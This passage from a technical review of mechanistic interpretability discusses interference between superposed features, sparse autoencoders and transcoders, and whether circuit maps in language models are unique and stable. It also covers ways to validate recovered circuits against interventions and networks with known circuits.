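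Now suppose that the next layer stores the same features in the same way and only has to receive a copy of each. Two connections of weight 1, from each neuron to its counterpart, are enough. To see what this means for the features, we drive one feature at a time and measure the next layer's activity along each of the three directions:

| Driven feature | Change along feature 1 | Change along feature 2 | Change along feature 3 |
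|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The two connections between neurons have become nine connections between features. Three of them copy the features, and the other six exist only because the arrows are not at right angles. Each connection between neurons also contributes to several connections between features. For example, the one from neuron 1 contributes 1 to the connection from feature 1 to itself, −0.5 to the connection from feature 2 to feature 1, and 0.25 to the connection from feature 3 to feature 2.

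An experimenter who drives feature 2 and records a unit aligned with feature 1 will therefore report an inhibitory connection of −0.5 that serves no purpose. Solving the balance equations does not remove it, because it is a direct connection. Assuming sparsity does not help either, because all nine connections are nonzero and the useless ones are half as strong as the useful ones.

### When a ReLU hides the interference

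Many units pass their input through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. If only feature 2 is active, with a strength of 1, the unit for feature 1 receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so the interference disappears. If feature 1 is also active at that strength, feature 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. If all three features are active at that strength, the output is 0 and feature 1 is lost. The interference also remains if an experimenter pushes feature 2 in the negative direction. A push of −1 produces an output of 0.5, as if feature 1 were weakly present.

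A network can tolerate this interference if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, always at strength 1, and we fit a linear regression to the output of the unit for feature 1. The coefficient of feature 1 is 1 − p, and those of features 2 and 3 are −p/2. With p = 0.02, they are 0.98 and −0.01, so the interference is small.

If an experimenter instead activates a random half of the features in each run, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.25. The interference looks half as strong as the real connection, rather than about a hundredth as strong. Driving many units at once makes sparse recovery efficient, but here it also reveals connections that have almost no effect on ordinary inputs.

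### Choosing features as units

If neurons mix features, the obvious remedy is to use the features themselves as units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to find these features. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder D multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimizes

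‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

This resembles the Lasso, except that training also learns the directions in D. In the two-neuron example, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) could come from feature 2 alone, with strengths (0, 1, 0). Strengths of (1, 2, 1) fit equally well, because the three arrows add up to zero. The penalty favours the first answer, whose strengths sum to 1 instead of 4. Some newer versions keep only the k largest strengths instead of using a penalty.

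A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, rather than reconstructing activations at one point. It uses a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Those units serve as the features, as in attribution graphs.

### Few active features can still have many connections

Sparse recovery of a map depends on sparse connections, but SAEs and transcoders limit only how many features are active at once, not how many connections there are between them. If 32 features are active at the input of an MLP block and 32 at its output, each output feature may depend on all 32 inputs, giving 1,024 connections for a single token. Conversely, if 1,000 features each feed only their own copy in the next layer, the connections are sparse even when all 1,000 features are active.

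Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train for both kinds of sparsity. They fit one SAE to the input x of an MLP block and another to its output y, keep the k strongest features in each, and minimize

(error in x) + (error in y) + (λ/k²) × (sum of all |Jᵢⱼ|),

where Jᵢⱼ is the slope of output feature i with respect to input feature j. With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. Only the slopes between active features matter, though, and with k = 32 there are 1,024 of these. In a small model, training such a pair took 72 minutes, little more than twice the 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

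In language models with up to 410 million parameters, this left far fewer large slopes than ordinary SAEs did. At a well-chosen λ, the reconstructions were only slightly worse, and the features were about as easy to interpret. The training picks features that make the connections look sparse, but at least part of the sparsity comes from what the model learned. When Farnik and colleagues applied the same training to a model with random weights, the connections were much less sparse.

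They also tested whether the slopes hold for larger changes. When they lowered an input feature by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. Many of these slopes are presumably close to zero, so the result may mainly show that weak connections stay weak. The test changed one feature at a time, so it provides little evidence about interactions between features. The method covers one MLP block at a time and does not handle attention.

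### Interference in trained models

Even if researchers found exactly the right features, the connections between them would still run through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than features, which creates useless connections alongside the useful ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly at Anthropic call these useless connections interference weights. They trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights differed between the two networks. In a more complex toy model, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them.

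Olah and colleagues consider compressed sensing as a way to separate the two, but point out that it may not work because it requires the network's weights to be a sum of separate contributions, one from each relation between features. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them in opposite directions along a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both. If the contributions added up, the weight would have to be 4, so a recovery method based on sums would start from the wrong equation.

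*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When this connection affects the model's prediction, it always makes the prediction worse.

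A connection's size sometimes did reflect its effect. The strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text, for example, help the model predict Chinese characters. But the strongest positive direct connections into a feature for line breaks came from the token's position in the text, and an indirect route through attention cancelled nearly all of their influence, as with the cancelling routes at the start.

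Turner and colleagues therefore ranked connections by how much they change the model's predictions on real text. The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million connections when written out between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing connections by their effect worked much better than removing the smallest ones.

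Removing 85% of the connections in a one-layer model still leaves about 50 million. In a random sample of all connections, 48% helped the predictions on average, although a few helped far more than the rest. Turner and colleagues estimate that, ignoring interactions, 2.4% of all connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million connections, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that filtering out interference will not produce a sparse map with these features, and that choosing better units is more promising.

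### When the learned features are wrong

When researchers train an SAE or transcoder with more features, one broad learned feature may split into several narrow ones. A feature for numbers might become separate features for dates, prices and page numbers. One connection in the map then becomes three, although the network has not changed.

A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a feature for animals is inactive on the word "dog" because a separate dog feature already covers it. In sentences about dogs, the animal feature's connections then seem to belong to the dog feature instead. A single feature can also still combine several meanings, and Turner and colleagues found several such features in their own transcoder.

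The features can fail to reproduce a large part of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test that replaced the activations at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as if it had been trained with 10% of its compute.

In a map of features, this remainder acts as a hidden unit. Suppose driving feature 1 by 1 raises feature 2 by 0.5 and the remainder by 0.2, and each of these affects a target with a strength of 0.5. The target then rises by 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Because the map omits the remainder, solving the balance equations gives a false direct connection of 0.10 from feature 1 to the target. Freezing the remainder at its original value removes the false connection, but it also removes the real influence of 0.10 that passes through the remainder.

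Such errors need not ruin the whole map, since accuracy fell gradually when Nitzan and colleagues hid units in their simulations. But their hidden units were separate oscillators, while a remainder is whatever the chosen features miss, so driving any of those features can change it.

Dunn and Battistin (2016), in *The appropriateness of ignorance in the inverse kinetic Ising model*, analysed a network of simple on-off units and found that ignoring some of them causes two errors. One is a systematic bias in the estimated connections. The other comes from correlations between the recorded and hidden units, and its size depends on connection strength. The second error seems especially relevant to a remainder, because the same activations determine both the remainder and the recorded features.

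Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse models, make the related objection that feature-based circuits may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Braun and colleagues look for units in the weights of an ordinary model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which measures its input along one direction and produces output along another. A second network learns to predict which of these parts the model needs for each token. It must be possible to remove any combination of the parts it marks as unnecessary without changing the model's predictions much. To enforce this, training includes a search for the combinations whose removal changes the predictions most.

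The requirement discourages splitting one part into many. Suppose the method replaced one real part with ten narrow copies and marked only one as necessary for a given token. Some tests would leave the other nine switched on, and their combined output would be far too large. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the number of parts in use stayed about the same when Braun and colleagues allowed up to four times as many parts. Transcoders kept splitting features under a similar test.

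The method used about 10,000 parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. With all the parts switched on, the loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. Using only the parts marked as necessary for each token left out a lot, and the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training compute.

The parts that the method marks as unnecessary are also not always safe to remove. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination of parts to remove, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search, but it is unclear how strong a search it should withstand.

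Turner and colleagues expect interference between these parts too, because the parts' outputs still share the residual stream. In the example of the doubled features, one could treat the single weight of 2 as one part that serves both features, but Olah and colleagues point out that features often share a weight only partly, which makes this treatment seem less natural.

### Functions spread over several heads

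An attention head can have several functions, and one function can be spread over several heads. He et al. replaced the attention layers of two language models with thousands of simpler units, each writing in a single direction. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, they used about 6,000 units per layer and kept the 64 most active for each token. About a quarter of the learned units corresponded to more than one of the original heads.

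One unit, for example, helps the model predict "you" when the current word came before "you" earlier in the text. Two heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to this unit. Ablating one head would remove only about half of this function, along with whatever else that head does.

Braun and colleagues found that most of the parts that determine where a layer attends have nonzero weights in every head. They call this weak evidence because a weight can be nonzero without mattering, but they also traced particular behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, across several heads.

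A map that treats each head as one unit can show several connections for a single relation, or one connection for several unrelated relations. Recording more numbers per head could separate the unrelated functions, but a researcher has to analyse two heads together to find a function they share.

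## Is there a single map to recover?

Even after researchers have chosen the units of a map, the evidence may fit more than one set of connections. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. The connections in a map can be unidentifiable for three unrelated reasons: the experiments may not separate two sources, different weights may compute the same function, or different parts of a network may each be enough to reproduce a behaviour.

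### Sources that always respond alike

Suppose that units A and B change by equal amounts in every experiment, and that a target always changes by the same amount as each of them. With a and b for the strengths of their connections to the target, every experiment gives the same equation:

a + b = 1

The data determine the sum of the strengths but not how to split it. Here are some of the solutions:

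| a | b | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 5 |

L1 minimization rules out the last row, where the strengths have opposite signs, but the other rows all have the same L1 norm. Depending on the software, the map could show a connection from A, from B or from both.

Tibshirani (2012) proves in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that the Lasso behaves the same way in general, with either one solution or infinitely many. When there are many, they all give the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute strengths, and no source has a positive strength in one solution and a negative strength in another. But the solutions can include different sources. In an example with five measurements and ten candidates, one algorithm returned four nonzero strengths and another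 returned three.

This happens only if the responses of some sources are linearly dependent, meaning that one source's responses are an exact combination of the others' (*On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator*, 2017). Tibshirani shows that the solution is unique with probability one if the measurements come from a continuous distribution. Noisy recordings of a driven network should usually meet this condition. Tables of ones and zeros, such as the lists of ablated heads that Bair and colleagues used, may not meet it, because two heads can be ablated in exactly the same runs.

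Even when L1 minimization has a unique solution, that solution can be wrong. Suppose only A feeds the target, with a strength of 1, but B always changes 1.01 times as much as A. The estimated strengths a and b must then satisfy a + 1.01b = 1, and the L1 solution is a = 0 and b ≈ 0.99. The connection is wrongly assigned to B because B changes more, so a smaller strength explains the same response.

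Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, add a penalty on squared strengths to the Lasso. This splits the strength between similar sources, so strongly correlated sources tend to enter or leave the model as a group. The map is then less likely to miss the real source, but it can include false ones. Tibshirani instead calculates the lowest and highest strength that each source has in any solution. For a + b = 1, both ranges run from 0 to 1, so the data don't establish either connection. Settling the question requires another experiment that changes A without changing B.

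### Different weights, same function

A network's inputs and outputs also can't uniquely determine its weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs for every input. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, describe two ways to change the weights of any ReLU network without changing its function. One is to reorder the units in a layer, together with their weights. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x).

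For example, suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 4 gives an activation of 8, which adds 24 to the next unit's input. If the weights are 4 and 1.5 instead, the same input gives an activation of 16, which again adds 24.

Neither change creates or removes a connection, because a zero weight stays zero and reordering only renames the units. But the size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. If a researcher kept only weights of at least 3, the map would lose the incoming connection in the first version of this network and the outgoing one in the second. Attribution graphs use the activation times the outgoing weight for their edges, and this product is 24 in both versions.

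Rolnick and Körding prove that in many ReLU networks these are the only ambiguities, so outputs alone can reveal the internal connections. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. Each unit switches at a boundary in input space. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat, while a later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

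The bend reveals the weight. Suppose two first-layer units compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a later unit has the input

0.5 · ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

The first unit is off where x₁ is negative, so the later unit switches at x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is positive, the later unit switches at x₂ = 1 − 0.5x₁, provided x₂ is also positive. The slope of the boundary changes from 0 to −0.5 at x₁ = 0, which shows that the first unit's weight is half the second's.

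The algorithm finds the boundaries by testing inputs along many lines and looking for points where the slope of the output changes. It identifies the flat boundaries first, which gives the first layer's weights up to scale and sign. It then follows the bent boundaries to work out the next layer, which also determines the signs.

The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks that meet two conditions, with vanishingly rare exceptions. The slope of the network's output must change at every boundary, and the boundaries of every two connected units must cross. The second condition can fail in ordinary networks. If an earlier unit is active only when a later one is off, a small change in the weight between them never affects the output, so no query can reveal the exact weight.

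Rolnick and Körding tested the algorithm on small networks, some of which they had trained to recognize handwritten digits. It recovered first layers very accurately. On second layers, it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights but got the rest right. The method needs exact outputs and fails if they are noisy. It also does not apply to transformers, because the softmax in attention is not piecewise linear.

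### Many explanations in tiny networks

If a model's weights are known, each direct slope between two chosen units has a single value on a given input, so in that sense there is one map. But researchers looking for a circuit want to know which subset of the connections is enough to produce a behaviour, and several different subsets can each be enough.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

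They ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activity matched each algorithm's steps, even under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

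When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because this left less of the network free. Language models do many tasks, so they might have fewer interpretations per task than their size suggests, but nobody can count them in a model that large.

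These totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ. The search covered all subsets, so a circuit that still works after gaining an idle connection counts twice. But Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits when they compared network sizes, so those totals are too low in that respect.

They also ask whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, any accurate circuit may be enough to predict what a model will do. The lack of a unique circuit is a bigger problem for someone who wants to change the model, because two accurate circuits can suggest different places to intervene.

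### Two circuits with few edges in common

Language models can also have several circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the Mary and John task. The search required each circuit to work with all other edges set to zero, and penalized reusing edges from circuits already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

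One reason is that a right-or-wrong test is lenient. Suppose 20 connections each add 1 to the right name's margin, and a circuit needs a margin of 5 to answer reliably. Any five connections are enough, so there are 15,504 minimal circuits. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for approximately linear networks.

A stricter test narrows the range of circuits that pass. When Chen and colleagues used edge pruning and required circuits only to produce the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When they required circuits to match all of the model's predictions, the two least similar shared 34%.

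Chen and colleagues argue that the different circuits are separate mechanisms, all active during normal operation. Their removal test gives some reason to doubt this. Without the first circuit's edges, the model did no better than guessing, although it still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent route, it should still have done the task. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model outweighs what remains of the second circuit.

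### Different edges, one mechanism?

Circuits with different edges may be versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other tokens, and then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and a mixed control. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

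The overlap columns below show the share of two circuits' combined edges that appears in both. The last column shows how much of the full circuits' accuracy remains with only the edges found in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 67% |
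| Pythia 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 14% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band, so most of the differences between circuits came from the search rather than from token frequency. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band also helped with the others. Adding them to the strict core raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for.

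A real difference in mechanism would probably have shown up in the circuits. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that either copied from the prompt or used a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

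The removal test also suggests a common mechanism in the Pythia models. Removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. If the circuits were separate routes, the others could have replaced the one removed.

Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. In the four larger models, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band, and the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But this worked best in the later layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would also pass this test if they produced their answers in the same format.

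Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, several sufficient subsets of one computation, and several independent routes. They have direct evidence for the first two but not the third. They studied one family of models on very simple tasks, mainly copying. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The study also uses the same task in every condition, so it does not show that different-looking circuits usually share a mechanism.

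Whether two circuits count as one mechanism also depends on how detailed the description is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit has more than one valid interpretation because it can be described at different levels of detail. "Find the earlier match and copy the next token" may describe all 75 circuits, but that description is not enough to determine which edges to draw.

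### Is a stable core enough?

One response to these findings is to map only a core of edges that keep appearing. In the copying task, this works well if the core includes edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions works badly, especially in the largest model, because the search often picks just one of several interchangeable edges, so none of them appears in every condition.

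Many studies evaluate a circuit by its components, which can hide this failure because they keep all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict core this way, its accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest than when they kept only the selected edges. A map can therefore include the right components but lack most of the connections they need to work.

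For the Mary and John task, the core is very small. Twenty circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the overlap penalty shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them. By chance, twenty circuits this sparse would share none. The 11 edges alone also produced the right name over 90% of the time. This supports the idea of a stable core, although edges that work in isolation need not work the same way inside the full model.

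### Alternatives within a group of neurons

On a smaller scale, the question is whether a group of neurons that changes a model's answer contains several subsets that could each change it alone. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar.

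For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons.

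In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the right answer had a small margin over the intermediate one. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This result is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and many of the questions appear more than once because several models answered them.

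Simple arithmetic could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and their effects add up. If the margin is 3, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 8, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. The measured effects did roughly add up, so at least some of the alternatives may reflect how easy the answer was to change rather than any special redundancy in the model.

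A separate experiment shows that an ablation result can have two explanations. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. The neurons might have carried information about the specific city, or they might have supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any such question. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, which favours the second explanation.

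### What sparsity can settle

Choosing the sparsest map over denser ones that fit the same data can identify which connections are present, if the real map is sparse and the experiments make the sources respond differently enough. But if a network spreads a signal over several connections, the sparsest map will leave some of them out.

Suppose units A and B always respond alike, and each feeds a target with a strength of 0.5. A map with a single connection of strength 1 from A fits every recording and has fewer connections than the real network. Ablating A shows that this map is wrong, because the target loses half of its input instead of all of it.

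A circuit from Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen in a language model. They searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest subset that still did the Mary and John task, and found a chain of three. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, and on its own it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of the three edges breaks the chain, but the full model's accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher.

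The chain probably relies on a shortcut. It includes the input that determines what the head copies, but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head presumably attends equally to every position. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the example sentence, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more and leave Mary with the higher score. The three edges would then really be able to do the task, but not in the way the full model does, where other heads find the repeated name and direct attention away from it.

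Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can pick out the right explanation. They ask why one should reject a completely different circuit just because it has one more node. In their experiments, sparsity did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation.

Assuming sparse connections is better justified for living neurons than for dense language models, because most neurons have few direct inputs, while nearly every pair of components in a dense model is linked.

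## How can a recovered map be checked?

A map can fit the data used to build it and still be wrong, so it needs further tests. The weakest test is to repeat the search and see whether it produces the same map. A stronger test is to check whether the map predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. The strongest is to run the method on a network whose connections are already known, although that network may differ from the one of interest.

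### Repeating the search

An edge's effect varies between prompts, so its average depends on which prompts the researchers use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the edge's mean effect. For the gradient estimates of edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean.

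Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a cut-off can still turn small differences in the averages into different maps. Suppose two edges have mean effects of 1 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation half its mean, and the cut-off keeps only one of them. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will have the larger average in almost a quarter of repeated experiments.

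Researchers can estimate this variation without new prompts by bootstrapping. They draw a data set of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and run the whole search again. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each of several tasks and models. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared 56% of their combined edges. The team tentatively suggests 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

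The 56% overlap may make the method look worse than it is. The overlap was 79% with newly generated prompts, which is puzzling because new prompts should vary at least as much as resampled ones. Many of the circuits were also poor. The bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect circuits that don't reproduce a behaviour to overlap.

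High overlap between fits would not prove a map right either. The thirty fits that Sachdeva and colleagues compared were all wrong, even though they were similar to one another.

### Changing the analysis as well

Bootstrapping changes only the data, but two competent researchers may also analyse the same data differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) varied seven choices for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small: how to score edges, what to replace ablated outputs with, which altered prompts to use, how to measure performance, how strict a threshold to set, how to word the prompts and which random seed to use. Every option came from published software. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

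The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges. Given the sizes Mahale reports, almost half of all pairs could not have shared more than 4%, whichever edges they contained.

Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate and whether the behaviour involves few or many components, as a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, describing many components in early layers, came from 41% of circuits, and the next, describing a few in late layers, came from 28%.

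Requiring everyone to measure performance the same way reduced the disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the circuits still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour happens, but a single circuit is weak evidence of its location. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication in Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

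### Do different circuits make the same mistakes?

The differences between two circuits' edges would matter less if the circuits behaved alike, so Mahale checked whether they were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies alone would produce, with 0 meaning no agreement beyond that level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

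Bayat Makou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for copying in the Pythia models. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits were right about 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. If two circuits were each right 87% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or 77%, of examples. At 95% accuracy, they would agree on about 90%. The observed agreement is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that the Pythia circuits make the same mistakes.

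The studies differ mainly in which circuits they compared. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search algorithm and one threshold per model, varied only the input tokens, and checked that the circuits worked. Mahale varied the whole analysis and kept circuits that did not work. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right 51% of the time, about what guessing between the two names would achieve. Mahale's largest circuits were 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of prompts, much like the Pythia circuits.

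The stronger evidence from Pythia is that edges found for one group of tokens also helped with the others, which Mahale did not test. Mahale's kappa may also be flawed, because the random seed determined which prompts were sampled. If circuits with different seeds were scored on different prompts, their mistakes wouldn't be expected to match. The two studies therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Accurate circuits can do the same task without making the same mistakes, and neither study shows that all defensible searches find the same mechanism.

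### Zero, mean or another prompt

One reason circuits differ is that researchers replace ablated outputs with different values. Suppose a head adds 10 to the right answer's score on one prompt, 8 on average over similar prompts, and 3 on a prompt with different names. If no other component reacts, the three usual replacements give three different effects:

| Replacement | Fall in the score | What the fall measures |
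|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | Everything the head adds, including what it adds to every prompt |
| Mean | 2 | How far the head's output on this prompt differs from its usual output |
| Output on the other prompt (resampling) | 7 | How much the difference between these two prompts matters |

Zero ablation is the right way to test what happens when the head contributes nothing, but it can push later components into unusual states. Mean ablation can miss a head that the model always needs. The result of resampling depends on which other prompt is used. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than to the other name in the sentence.

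The size of the perturbation also matters. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to prompt tokens, the circuit they found depended on the amount of noise. A connection found with one type and size of perturbation may be absent with another, even if both measurements are correct.

### Predicting new interventions

Many studies test circuits on new prompts. Li and Subramani, for example, extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts per task, then used 200 other prompts to measure the damage from ablation. This tests whether a circuit still matters for new text. A map of connections should also predict the effects of new interventions. Triplett and colleagues tested this with unseen groups of neurons, and Shah and colleagues with new random ablations.

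The new interventions have to be ones for which the rival maps predict different responses. For example, an intervention could change only one of two sources that always changed together in the earlier experiments.

Researchers often choose between circuits by how closely each one reproduces the model's predictions when they replace everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits. They started from circuits that other researchers had already analysed and swapped some components or edges for others, which kept the size the same. They then compared the scores with how often each circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts. (For the later-year task, they instead counted valid answers.)

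On four tasks in ordinary language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4% to 8% of pairs, even when both the score and the final test used resampling. For circuits from four standard search methods, the rate was 13% to 24%. Some of these reversals may be harmless, since the score covers the model's whole prediction while the final test counts only answers. Others were large, with hundreds of pairs differing by at least five percentage points.

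When the score used zero ablation instead, the error rate on the later-year task rose from 4% to 53%. The final test still used resampling, so the design favours scores that use resampling too. Even so, the result shows that a circuit that does well under one kind of ablation may do badly under another. Geng and colleagues also selected 100 pairs in which the score repeatedly ranked the worse circuit higher. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of these rankings, which suggests that the artificial inputs caused many of the errors.

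### Building a network with a known answer

A map with the wrong connections can still make good predictions, so researchers also test their methods on cases where they know the answer. For example, *S³martCirc* (2026) treats the Mary and John circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand as correct, and counts how many of its components each method recovers. This is a weak standard because the hand-found circuit may be incomplete or one of several.

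A stronger option is to build the circuit into the network. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the role of every component is known. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of the resulting weights are zero and the features do not share neurons. A method could do well on such a network and fail on an ordinary one.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits, mostly taken from Tracr programs. Suppose one step of a program checks whether a word is repeated, and they assign this step to one attention head. They run the network on two texts and replace the head's output on the first text with its output on the second. They then train the network to give the answer the program would give on the first text if the result of its repetition check came from the second.

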